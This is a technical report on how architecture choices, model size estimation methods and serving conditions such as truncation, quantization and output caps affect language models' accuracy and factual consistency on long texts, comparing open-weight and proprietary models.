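Released models differ in data, tokenizer, architecture and training all at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. To separate these influences, Ai2, a non-profit research institute, trained OlmPool, a set of 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It trained every model on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, with the same tokenizer and learning rate, and then on 10 billion tokens of long text in sequences of 64,000 tokens. *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the models.

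The models differ mainly in four choices, each with an ordinary engineering benefit. The main measure was HELMET, a set of tests that includes finding facts, ranking passages and answering questions. The last column of the table gives the effect on HELMET scores at 32,000 tokens. *OlmPool* (2026), Ai2's announcement of the project, lists most of the model families in the table.

| Choice | What it does | Benefit | Used in | Effect alone |
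|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK normalization | Rescales queries and keys to a standard size | More stable training | Olmo 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3 | −4 to −6 points, including a change in where other normalization steps go |
| Grouped-query attention | Makes several heads share keys and values | Less memory | Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3 | −2 points with 8 sets of keys and values instead of 32 |
| Sliding-window attention | Limits three layers in four to the latest 4,096 tokens | Less memory | Olmo 3, Gemma 3 | About −1 point |
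| Short pretraining sequences | Uses 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192 | Faster training | Llama 2, Qwen3 | −1 to −2 points |

Combining these choices lowered scores far more than making one alone. Sliding windows lowered the score by about 1 point in a model without grouped-query attention, but by an average of 9 points in models with it. The worst model combined both with QK normalization and scored 29.9, which is 47 per cent below the best model's 56.4. The number of the four choices present in a model explained 67 per cent of the variation in scores, more than a formula that weighted each choice separately. Models with all four did not always do worse than models with three, perhaps because a sliding window and short training sequences restrict a model in similar ways.

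Bertsch and colleagues concentrate on scores at 32,000 tokens, but their full results also show how far each design declined.

| Design | HELMET, 8,000 → 32,000 tokens | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Best in OlmPool | 60.8 → 56.4 | 93% |
| Llama 3 | 57.8 → 52.4 | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 56.9 → 46.9 | 82% |
| Olmo 3 | 58.4 → 47.5 | 81% |
| Worst in OlmPool | 42.9 → 29.9 | 70% |

The middle three are models Ai2 built to those designs, not the released ones. They score within 2 points of each other at 8,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens the Llama design leads by about 5 points. These results may overstate how well the Qwen design performs, because Ai2 trained it on sequences of 8,192 tokens, while Alibaba used 4,096.

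These differences were hard to predict from short-context tests. Scores on 16 standard benchmarks before the long-context training stage explained only 17 per cent of the variation in HELMET scores after it. A developer could therefore choose a design that seems fine for most of its training and discover its weakness with long contexts only at the end.

In the first table, a loss of 1 or 2 points from one choice could easily be chance. Four pairs of OlmPool models differ only in their random starting weights, and the two models in each pair score 1.2 to 4.5 points apart at 32,000 tokens. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a 9-point average loss or for the 26.5-point gap between the best and worst models, although the exact 47 per cent figure depends on a single run of each.

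More training did not remove the differences between the designs. The worst design still scored lower after 50 billion tokens of long text than the Llama design did after 1 billion. In two longer runs, the gap between the designs stayed fairly constant from 140 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Three of the models ranked in the same order when they were extended with YaRN instead of a higher base.

The attention patterns offer a partial explanation. Models with QK normalization put less attention on a fact hidden in the text and had weaker attention sinks, the early tokens that absorb spare attention. Rescaling queries and keys tends to limit how far one token's attention score can rise above the rest, and a token needs a larger margin to stand out in a long text. Across the 26 models, those with stronger sinks tended to perform better on long texts.

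Bertsch and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 handles long texts well mainly because of its architecture. Their experiment shows only that the architecture does well on Ai2's data. Because they used the same data throughout, they couldn't measure how much Meta's own data helped. Training clearly matters too, since DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 are the same size but differed considerably in fabrication rate.

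The OlmPool models were also trained on few tokens by current standards. Bayram found that the number of retrieval heads in OLMo-2 7B more than tripled, but only after about 2 trillion tokens of training, over ten times what most OlmPool models received. The OlmPool models also weren't instruction-tuned, so the experiments don't measure fabrication or declining to answer.

### What different kinds of attention keep

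A model with full attention stores a key and a value for every token it has read. Each layer can look up any of these tokens exactly, but memory use grows with the length of the text. Grouped-query attention makes the stored entries smaller by sharing keys and values between heads, and the latent attention in DeepSeek's models compresses them, but both still keep an entry for each token.

Sliding-window attention keeps the exact keys and values for the most recent tokens and discards the rest. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses windows of 4,096 tokens, or about six pages of a contract. If a sixty-page bundle of contracts has a notice clause on page 10 and the question comes after page 60, the windowed layers can't attend to the clause directly.

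Linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary of all the text so far and updates it with each new token. Older details become less precise as text is added, and an exact figure such as "45 days" may be lost. Hybrid models combine memory-saving layers such as these with full-attention layers, often in a ratio of three to one. The full-attention layers can still find the exact figure in the earlier text.

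*Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, compares these designs using the same data. The company's researchers converted Qwen3 4B to each design with further training, and also trained models with 1.9 billion parameters from scratch. The table gives RULER scores at 4,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

| Attention | Converted from Qwen3 4B | Trained from scratch |
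|---|---|---|
| Full | 92.9 → 84.7 → 65.9 | 76.1 → 69.1 → 48.8 |
| Sliding-window hybrid | 91.3 → 78.9 → 66.3 | 74.5 → 67.9 → 56.6 |
| Linear hybrid | 86.4 → 76.5 → 68.0 | 79.8 → 70.4 → 59.9 |
| Kuaishou's summary hybrid | 93.0 → 86.7 → 71.7 | 80.7 → 72.3 → 65.4 |

Kuaishou's own design adds a summary token after every eight ordinary tokens, so distant text stays available in condensed form. It scored highest at all three lengths in both tests. The company has an interest in that result, and its training data included sequences modelled on long-text benchmarks.

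Among the standard designs, the sliding-window hybrid lost 12 points between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens when converted from Qwen3, compared with 8 for full attention. Both lost about 7 when trained from scratch. The conversion probably favoured full attention, because Qwen3 4B already used it. From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, full attention lost the most in both tests, possibly because its layers spread their attention over every token. Discarding text in some layers therefore doesn't always produce a steeper decline, and results at 32,000 tokens may not hold at 128,000.

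### What is known about proprietary models

Proprietary developers rarely publish how much training a model had at its stated context length, which RoPE base it uses or how many of its layers can attend to the whole input, and these details can't be inferred from the stated length. Testers also can't count retrieval heads or measure attention sinks without the model's weights.

Some companies that sell proprietary models also release open-weight ones, which give a few hints about how the proprietary models are built. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use sliding-window attention, according to the *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report*, and Google's Gemma 3 combines it with grouped-query attention and QK normalization. But GPT-5 and Gemini may be built differently. A developer that serves its own model has different reasons to save memory than one that designs a model for other people's hardware.

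These design differences limit what a comparison of equally sized models can show. OlmPool's designs differed by up to 26.5 points at 32,000 tokens, with nearly the same number of parameters and identical data. If a proprietary model lost 10 fewer points than an open-weight model of the same size, a better combination of design choices could account for the whole difference. The open-weight model's developer could adopt that combination and still publish the weights.

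## What similar size can mean when one model's size is secret

Comparing Claude Haiku 4.5 with an open-weight model of similar size requires choosing a measure of size, then estimating Haiku's size because Anthropic doesn't disclose it. The choice of measure can change which of two models counts as larger, and the estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or more.

### Six measures of size

People describe a model's size by its total parameters, its active parameters, the computation used to train it, its speed, its price or its place in a product range. These measures can rank models differently, as two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family show. Qwen3.5 122B-A10B is a mixture-of-experts model with 122 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active. It has more total parameters than Qwen3.5 27B but fewer active ones, because Qwen3.5 27B is dense and uses all 27 billion of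 its parameters.

| Measure | Which model is larger |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 122B-A10B, by 4.5 times |
| Active parameters | 27B, by 2.7 times |
| Training compute | 27B, by about 2.7 times if both trained on the same amount of text |
| Speed | 27B, which does more computation per token and so usually runs more slowly |
| Price | Either, since 122B-A10B needs more memory and 27B more computation |
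| Product range | 122B-A10B, going by the names |

The figure for training compute uses a common rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per active parameter per training token. Developers can train a small model on far more text than a large one, so two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in parameter count. Product labels such as "mini" and "flash" indicate a model's size only relative to others from the same developer.

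Total parameter count is probably the best measure of size for comparing declines, since it predicted retained accuracy better than active parameter count did in both RIKER and MEMLENS.

### Output probabilities, speed and price

In early 2024, outsiders could measure one dimension of a proprietary model, its width, quite precisely. The width is the length of the internal list of numbers that a language model's last layer turns into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the width is *d*, every set of scores the model can produce is a combination of *d* basic sets.

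Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used this to measure OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected its full output probabilities for nearly 6,000 prompts and counted how many were not combinations of the others. The count stopped rising at about 4,600. They took the true width to be 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the count.

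Finlayson and colleagues thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably had about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models of its width have about 7 billion parameters. The total could be much higher, since a mixture-of-experts model can add experts without becoming wider. Their method works only if the service returns token probabilities and lets users make chosen tokens more likely. OpenAI appears to have responded to a similar paper by making this kind of extraction far more expensive.

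Speed and price are still visible for any model on sale. The hardware has to read the active parameters from memory to generate each token, so a faster model probably has fewer of them. A developer that wants to make a profit must charge more than the hardware costs. But estimating a parameter count from either figure requires guessing the developer's hardware, how many requests it handles at once, how compactly it stores each parameter and the developer's profit margin. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty at a factor of two or more, citing the research group Epoch AI. Speed also depends mainly on active parameters, so it is a poor guide to the total.

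### Lower bounds from memorised text

Larger models memorize more of the famous texts that appear in nearly every training set. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses this to estimate a model's size from its text output alone. Each model predicts the next word after fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 well-known works, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Each model answers about 123,000 of these prompts.

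Nikolić fitted a curve relating these scores to size for 19 dense open-weight models. When the curve was refitted leaving out one model at a time, it estimated the omitted model's size to within a factor of two every time. A second test compares two models directly, and when it identified one as larger, it was correct about 90 per cent of the time. The lower bound on a new model's size is half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense model it clearly beats, whichever is higher.

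These estimates tend to be too low for mixture-of-experts models because the curve is based on dense ones. Nikolić tested 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models and reports that no lower bound exceeded the true size, but the bound of 151 billion parameters for WizardLM-2 8x22B probably did. The paper lists that model at 176 billion, which is 8 times 22. However, the model is a version of Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion because its experts share some parameters.

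The other 15 lower bounds were valid but loose, at 11 to 60 per cent of the true size. For Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, the bound was 35 billion parameters. A tester could use that bound to rule out a match with an 8-billion-parameter model, but not to choose between models with 40 billion and 400 billion parameters.

### Estimates from obscure facts

Li measures how many obscure facts a model can recall. A model can often work out the answer to a maths problem, but it can give the year a small museum opened only if it has stored that fact. The number of parameters limits how much it can store. Earlier studies put the capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

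The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. An easy one asks for the capital of Norway, and a very hard one asks which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa in northern Russia flows into. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. Most of the hard ones came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer-science researchers. Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions into tiers. A question belongs to a model's tier if that model answers it correctly and the next smaller one does not. None of the six answered the questions in the top tier correctly.

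A model's score, *A*, is its average accuracy across the seven tiers, and wrong answers and refusals both count as zero. Li compared the scores of 93 open-weight models with their total parameters in billions, *N*, and fitted the line

*A* = 0.159 × log₁₀(*N*) + 0.242.

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds 15.9 percentage points. Solving for *N* gives the estimate for a model of unknown size:

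*N* = 10^((*A* − 0.242) / 0.159).

In the fit, size accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in scores (R-squared of 0.91), partly because the models range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters account for 67 per cent of the variation and active parameters for 41 per cent, so the estimates track total size more closely than active size. The formula gives 216 billion parameters for Qwen3.5 122B-A10B and 55 billion for Qwen3.5 27B.

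Li also refitted the line without each model in turn. Half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and the 90 per cent interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. An estimate of 30 billion parameters therefore has an interval of roughly 9 to 96 billion. That range includes Llama 3.1 70B and nearly reaches Llama 3.1 8B, which declined faster than the 70B model on RULER up to 32,000 tokens.

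### How refusals shrink the estimate

A model that has learned a fact but refuses to state it gets the same score as one that has never seen it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 per cent on Li's test, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1 per cent. Li attributes most of the fall to refusals, which rose from 15 to 85 per cent of the questions in the fifth tier.

If a tester took both scores at face value, the fall would imply a change in size of

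10^(21.5 / 15.9) ≈ 22 times,

from about 1.1 trillion parameters to 49 billion. Nikolić's lower bound for Sonnet 4 is 405 billion, more than eight times that estimate and well above the top of its band, 157 billion. The two methods can't both be right about this model, and its many refusals make the lower figure harder to believe.

Some open-weight models have the same problem. Hermes 3 405B, which also declines many questions, gets an estimate of 22 billion parameters. Li excluded the models with the most extreme refusal rates from the calibration, along with models that later training had damaged. The 3.2-times band therefore doesn't account for proprietary models that behave like them. Li treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

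This error could bias a study of factual consistency. Training a model to decline when it is unsure may lower its fabrication rate, but it may also make the model look smaller on this test. A tester who relied on the estimate would pair a cautious proprietary model with an open-weight model that is too small, and might conclude that the proprietary model stays unusually consistent for its size.

### The outside check and the revision

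The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the analysis and found two serious problems.

The first error was in the scoring. That version took off a point for each wrong answer, so small models that guessed a lot should have had negative scores in the hard tiers. According to the paper, that version kept these negative scores, but the code replaced them with zero. This raised the scores of small models and flattened the line relating score to size, so a high score corresponded to a much larger model than it would have otherwise.

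Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers had the same name. After they fixed both problems, the estimates for the largest proprietary models fell from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. They did not trust the new figure either, and took the size of the change as evidence that the method was unreliable.

Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review. In the reply, estimates of GPT-5.5's size ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and calibration set. Li also conceded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

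The revised version removes the penalty for wrong answers, so scores can't be negative, and drops 89 faulty questions. It estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. This 3.2-times band covers the error under one scoring rule, and a different rule can move some estimates nearly as far. With a two-point penalty and the old floor at zero, the line fits slightly better, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion and the one for GPT-4.1 falls from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion.

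### Estimates for small proprietary models

Li's main list of estimates covers larger models, but the full results also include scores for small ones. The table applies the formula to the small models' scores. The share declined is for the fifth tier. The last column gives Nikolić's lower bound where there is one.

| Model | Estimated parameters | 90% band | Share declined | Lower bound from memorised text |
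|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10B | 3–32B | 83% | 2B |
| GPT-5 nano | 23B | 7–74B | 89% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28B | 9–88B | 81% | 49B |
| GPT-5 mini | 93B | 29–298B | 73% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96B | 30–306B | 34% | 27B |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 338B | 105B–1.1T | 27% | 12B |

For Haiku 4.5, the lower bound is above the central estimate but within the band. If both the bound and the band are right, the model has between 49 and 88 billion parameters, though it could be larger because of its many refusals. Letting Haiku reason before answering raises the estimate from 28 to 47 billion, even though its parameter count doesn't change.

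The two methods are harder to reconcile for GPT-5.4 mini. Nikolić's curve gives 21 billion parameters before halving, while Li's formula gives 338 billion. For the open-weight mixture-of-experts models, the curve's estimate was never less than about a fifth of the true size. If that holds for GPT-5.4 mini, the model has at most about 106 billion parameters, which is at the very bottom of Li's band. OpenAI may also have trained the model not to reproduce famous texts, which would make it look smaller on Nikolić's test.

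The estimates for gpt-3.5-turbo differ in the same way. They are about 7 billion active parameters based on its width, 17 billion parameters based on its memory of famous texts, and about 245 billion based on its knowledge of obscure facts. A mixture-of-experts model with few active parameters and a large total could produce all three estimates, but so could errors in any of the methods. The tests may also have used different versions of the model.

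Product labels don't indicate size consistently either. By these estimates, GPT-5.4 mini has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-5 mini, while GPT-5.4 nano has fewer than half as many as GPT-5 nano. So it would be a mistake to match every "mini" with open-weight models of a single size, unless the estimates are badly wrong.

### Release dates

Two models of equal size can differ because one is newer. Li compared open-weight models of different ages while holding size constant. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points for each month later a model was released. Knowledge of obscure facts hardly changed, and Sturb and LawrenceC confirmed that result in several other analyses.

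Models can also get better at using long texts without changing size, as DeepSeek did between V3 and V3.1. Much of the difference between a 2024 open-weight model and a 2026 proprietary one may come from two years of progress in training.

Choosing models released at the same time doesn't fully solve this, because open-weight developers tend to reach a given level of ability later than proprietary developers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay with an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it finds when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score.

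On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days before that date. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The delay at release has ranged from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 for Ergo, with 71 for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

Raschka's figures cover the general ability of the strongest models, so the delay may be different for small models or long texts. Part of the delay may also come from differences in size, which outsiders can't check because only Anthropic knows how large the Claude models are.

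Matching by release date suits someone choosing a model today, but the result will partly reflect open-weight models lagging behind proprietary ones. Matching by general ability removes some of this lag by pairing a newer open-weight model with an older proprietary one. It may also hide part of the effect under study, because a model that handles long texts well is likely to score higher on general tests too. A tester can reduce this problem by including open-weight models released both before and after the proprietary one and checking whether the result depends on which is used.

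### Which matches are defensible

Published sizes give the best match. If a proprietary developer publishes both total and active parameters, a tester can look for an open-weight model that is close on both and was released at about the same time. Without those figures, the estimates can rule out some pairings but are too uncertain to show that two models are the same size.

The next best option is to pair models from one developer, which are likely to have more in common than models from different companies. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, share a tokenizer with GPT-5. Li's formula gives 16 billion parameters for gpt-oss-20b and 106 billion for gpt-oss-120b, both close to their real sizes. It gives 23 billion for GPT-5 nano and 93 billion for GPT-5 mini, so their closest matches by estimated size are gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b respectively. However, GPT-5 nano could be much larger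 than its score suggests, because it declined 89 per cent of the questions in the fifth tier, while gpt-oss-20b declined only about 4 per cent. A study could present these as pairs from one developer, but not as pairs of equal size.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Flash, which it sells as a service, and its open-weight Qwen3.5 35B-A3B are a closer pair. Both scored 54.8 per cent on Li's test, with similar results in every tier. The formula estimates that both have about 84 billion parameters, more than twice the open-weight model's actual 35 billion. Their similar results are therefore better evidence that the two models are similar in size than the estimate is.

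Shared mistakes can help to confirm such a match. Li found that when two models both answered an obscure question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 30 to 55 per cent of the time if they were known to share parameters, and almost never if they came from different developers. If a proprietary model proved to have the same parameters as an open-weight one, its size would be known. Any difference in how their factual consistency declined with longer contexts would then have to come from how their providers run them.

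Cost is the other defensible basis for comparison, and it can be used without knowing either model's size. A tester can give each model the same texts and questions, total the cost, and compare models that cost about the same. The total should cover the whole job, because tokenizers differ and some models generate long reasoning before they answer. A buyer can use this comparison to see which model is more reliable for the money. It can't show whether open-weight models decline faster than proprietary models of equal size, since price also reflects the provider's hardware and profit margin and can change while the model stays the same.

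## How serving conditions and hidden components change the result

Two services can run the same weights and still give different answers about the same contract. A tester who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware controls the software and settings that affect its answers. With a proprietary model, a tester controls only a few of these and can't see most of the rest. If a proprietary model's factual consistency declines steeply as the context gets longer, the cause could be the model or the way its developer runs it.

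### The path of a long request

Suppose a user sends the sixty-page bundle of contracts, about 40,000 tokens, to a model over the internet. A routing program passes the request to one of many servers. The service may put its own instructions, called a system prompt, in front of the user's text before tokenizing everything.

The service next checks the length. If its limit is below 40,000 tokens, it may reject the request or cut the text to fit. If the cut removes the 45-day clause, the model can correctly reply that the text it received gives no notice period, but the tester will record a retrieval failure. The error won't show up in the fabrication rate, because if the full text can't answer a question, the correct reply is the same after the cut.

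Some models need a setting changed before they can handle long inputs. Qwen 2.5 originally supported 32,000 tokens and needs YaRN, which stretches its position encoding, to reach 128,000 (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025, *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*). The bundle would be too long for a copy of the model without YaRN.

The server stores the text's keys and values in the KV cache. To save memory, a provider can store this cache, the weights or both at lower numerical precision. Sampling settings such as temperature affect the reply, and an output cap cuts it off at a fixed length, even if the model is still reasoning. Other software may then filter or reformat the reply.

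The table shows what testers can find out about each step. The entries for proprietary models draw partly on Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*

| Step | Open-weight model run by the tester | Proprietary model |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Tester sees and controls them | Usually hidden in chat products; Anthropic publishes part of Claude's |
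| Tokenizing | Tokenizer is public | Often only token counts from the developer |
| Length limit | Tester sets it | Developer states a window |
| Context extension | Tester sets it | Hidden |
| Precision of weights and KV cache | Tester chooses it | Almost always hidden |
| Sampling | Tester controls it | Tester controls some settings |
| Output cap | Tester sets it | Tester can usually set it, up to the developer's maximum |

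An open-weight model hosted by a provider falls between the open-weight and proprietary categories. The tester can inspect the published weights and tokenizer but may not know how the provider has changed or configured them.

Hidden steps distort the measured decline only when they affect short and long texts differently. If a system prompt lowers a model's score by three points on both, the loss cancels out when the tester subtracts one score from the other. Truncation and context-extension settings can affect long texts alone, so their effect stays in the result and looks like a weakness of the model.

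### Checking whether an endpoint matches the published weights

An endpoint is one provider's running copy of a model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check whether an endpoint's replies differ statistically from those of the published weights. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference copy, collects several replies from each, and counts the positions at which two replies to a prompt have the same character. The distance between the two copies is

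(average match between two reference replies) + (average match between two endpoint replies) − 2 × (average match between a reference reply and an endpoint reply).

If both copies produce replies with the same probabilities, the expected distance is zero. The tester compares the measured distance with the distances that arise by chance when both sets of replies come from the reference.

In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints from nine providers, covering four Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. They compared each endpoint with the weights at two standard precisions and flagged it only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints did: Perplexity's for all four models, Amazon Bedrock's for three, Groq's for two, and one each from Fireworks AI and Replicate. Perplexity's copy of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

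A failed test shows that an endpoint's replies differ from the reference's, but not that they are worse. On programming problems, endpoints further from the reference tended to differ more from it in accuracy, but the correlation was only moderate. Perplexity's replies seemed less varied than the reference's, though a different sampling setting could also cause this. An endpoint that passes may still differ from the reference, because the test sometimes misses real changes.

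All the prompts were short, so a provider that truncated every input to 8,000 tokens could have passed. The main task was to continue a 100-character passage from Wikipedia. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin disclose the connection and state that no tested provider saw the results before publication.

At the time, only two of the nine providers disclosed changes that could alter a model's replies. Together AI mentioned lower-precision weights, and Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching, which reuses stored replies for similar requests.

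Testers can use the same method to compare a proprietary service's replies with its earlier ones. This would show whether the service changed between their short-text and long-text runs, but not whether it was running as its developer intended.

### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) is a larger and more recent comparison that measures accuracy directly. The company tested 103 endpoints of six open-weight models between 8 October and 4 November 2026. As the reference, it ran each model itself, using the official weights at the recommended precision.

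The index combines three tests:

- BFCL-500 has 500 tasks in which the model must call software tools correctly.
- HLE-250 has 250 hard academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam.
- AA-LCR-25 has 25 questions about sets of long documents.

Artificial Analysis expresses each score as a percentage of the reference's score and averages the three percentages. An endpoint counts as below the reference if its whole 95 per cent confidence interval is under 100 per cent.

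| Model | Endpoints | In line with reference | Below reference | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 97.5–101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 16 | 10 | 67.2–99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 17 | 5 | 78.6–104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 11 | 5 | 78.2–104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 91.0–101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 3 | 2 | 93.4–99.9 |
| Total | 103 | 79 | 24 | 67.2–104.2 |

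If every endpoint had matched its reference, only two or three would have fallen below it by chance. The differences between providers are therefore real, but most have little to do with reading long texts.

Output caps caused the largest losses. On HLE-250, the GLM-5.3 reference scored 63.6 per cent. An endpoint that capped output at 32,000 tokens scored 24.8 per cent, and one that capped it at 16,384 scored 7.6 per cent, because the caps cut off the model's reasoning before it answered. A score of 7.6 per cent lowers the overall index by about 29 points, even if the endpoint matches the reference on the other two tests. A third GLM-5.3 endpoint scored 19.6 per cent because the model often repeated itself until it reached the limit.

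Some endpoints produced less reasoning even though it was not cut off. Two copies of GLM-5.3 Flash generated about 30 per cent fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same requested settings. They scored 48.4 and 48.6 per cent on HLE-250, compared with 55.4 per cent for the reference.

Other losses came from the software that handles tool calls. Two Muse Spark Open endpoints returned booking IDs as numbers when the tool expected text, and lost 8 to 9 points on BFCL-500, but they stayed within 2 points of the reference on the long-document test. Request timeouts and streams that ended early also removed some of the longest answers.

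Endpoints that served 4-bit weights mostly did well. All three 4-bit endpoints for GLM-5.3 Flash scored in line with its 8-bit reference, and one scored 104.2, the highest of any endpoint for that model. A 4-bit copy of Muse Spark Open also matched its 16-bit reference.

### What its long-context test can detect

The long-context test gives the model about 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words) per question and requires reasoning across several documents, which is harder than finding a single clause. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists three likely reasons for an endpoint to fail: a context window that is too small, truncated input and empty replies.

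Each endpoint answers the 25 questions 25 times, up from ten in the first version of the index. This narrowed the average margin of error on the test from 4.7 to 2.6 points. The margin reflects only variation between repeated answers, so it doesn't show how endpoints would compare on other questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the full version of the test from its main Intelligence Index in October 2026, but still uses these 25 questions to compare endpoints.

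One endpoint scored below its reference on both the long-document test and HLE-250, although Artificial Analysis could observe no cut-off or reduced reasoning. Long-context recall was clearly not the main loss overall, but the index could miss moderate losses because an endpoint that lost a tenth of its long-context score would drop only 3.3 points on the index, less than the average margin of 4.3.

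When it launched the index in August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that small context windows were truncating long-context tasks on some gpt-oss-120b endpoints. OpenAI's page for the model, *gpt-oss-120b*, lists a context window of 131,072 tokens. A 100,000-token input leaves about 31,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer, so even a slightly lower limit can affect the result.

Providers may have fixed this since. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists context windows of 128,000 or 131,000 tokens for all 15 providers. A provider's record with one model may also be a poor guide to its record with another, though the 2024 tests and this benchmark measure different things. Amazon Bedrock, which failed on three Llama models in 2024, scores 104 per cent of the reference in this benchmark, and Together AI, which passed every test in 2024,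 scores 81 per cent.

The index uses long texts of only one length, so it can't show how much any endpoint declines between short and long texts. It also excludes proprietary models because outsiders can't run a reference copy of them.

### Lower precision on long inputs

Controlled experiments are less reassuring about 4-bit weights. Developers have usually released weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization rounds them to 8 or 4 bits, which cuts their memory use to about a half or a quarter. Mekala and colleagues compared five open-weight Llama and Qwen models at 16 bits with versions quantized in five ways. Their tests included finding hidden facts in texts of 8,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

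Both 8-bit methods lost less than 1 point on average across all models and tasks, while the 4-bit methods AWQ, GPTQ and BNB-nf4 lost 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. Losses on fact-finding tended to grow with the length of the text, and one 4-bit method lost an average of 23 points at 128,000 tokens. A model quantized this way would seem to degrade faster as the text gets longer than the version its developer released. The researchers suggest that rounding errors in the position encoding may build up over long distances.

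The damage from quantization also depended on the model. In a test with 26 languages, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on long texts when quantized with BNB-nf4, a 4-bit method, while Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6. Most of Llama's loss probably came from languages other than English, because 4-bit methods lowered the five models' average English score by only 2 to 5 points.

Quantization may also change how often a model declines to answer. When asked to write biographies without source text, Llama 3.1 70B gave no checkable facts in 29 per cent of its replies at 16 bits and 52 per cent with BNB-nf4. A similar increase when models answer questions about documents could lower both the fabrication rate and retrieval reliability.

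Roig's RIKER test includes Qwen3 235B at full precision and at 8 bits. The table gives overall accuracy.

| Qwen3 235B | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 90.2% | 79.9% | 69.9% |
| 8-bit | 88.5% | 79.8% | 69.5% |

The 8-bit version started slightly lower but declined no faster, which fits the small 8-bit losses that Mekala and colleagues found.

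The KV cache can be more sensitive to quantization than the weights. *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (2024) tested inputs of up to 16,000 tokens. Most models stayed within a 2 per cent loss with a 4-bit cache on texts under 4,000 tokens but needed an 8-bit cache on longer ones. Some lost noticeable accuracy on long texts even at 8 bits.

The 4-bit results in the Endpoint Accuracy Index don't contradict these findings. Mekala and colleagues applied general-purpose methods to models from 2024, while the developers of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3 originally released most of those models' weights in a 4-bit format. The references for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and both GLM models also store the KV cache at 8 bits. If that storage reduces accuracy on long texts, the index can't detect the loss because the reference has it too.

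### Software versions and routing errors

The same weights at the same precision can behave differently under different software. Roig compared seven models on Nvidia and AMD servers at 32,000 tokens. Accuracy differed by less than 1 point, except for DeepSeek V3.1, which scored 2 to 3 points higher on the Nvidia servers.

Its fabrication rate differed more. On the Nvidia servers, it rose gradually with temperature, from 6.35 to 8.43 per cent. On the AMD servers, it was exactly 14.38 per cent at three different temperatures, which is suspicious because temperature normally changes at least a few answers. At 128,000 tokens, the AMD rate did vary with temperature, from 7.71 per cent at zero to 9.79 per cent at one.

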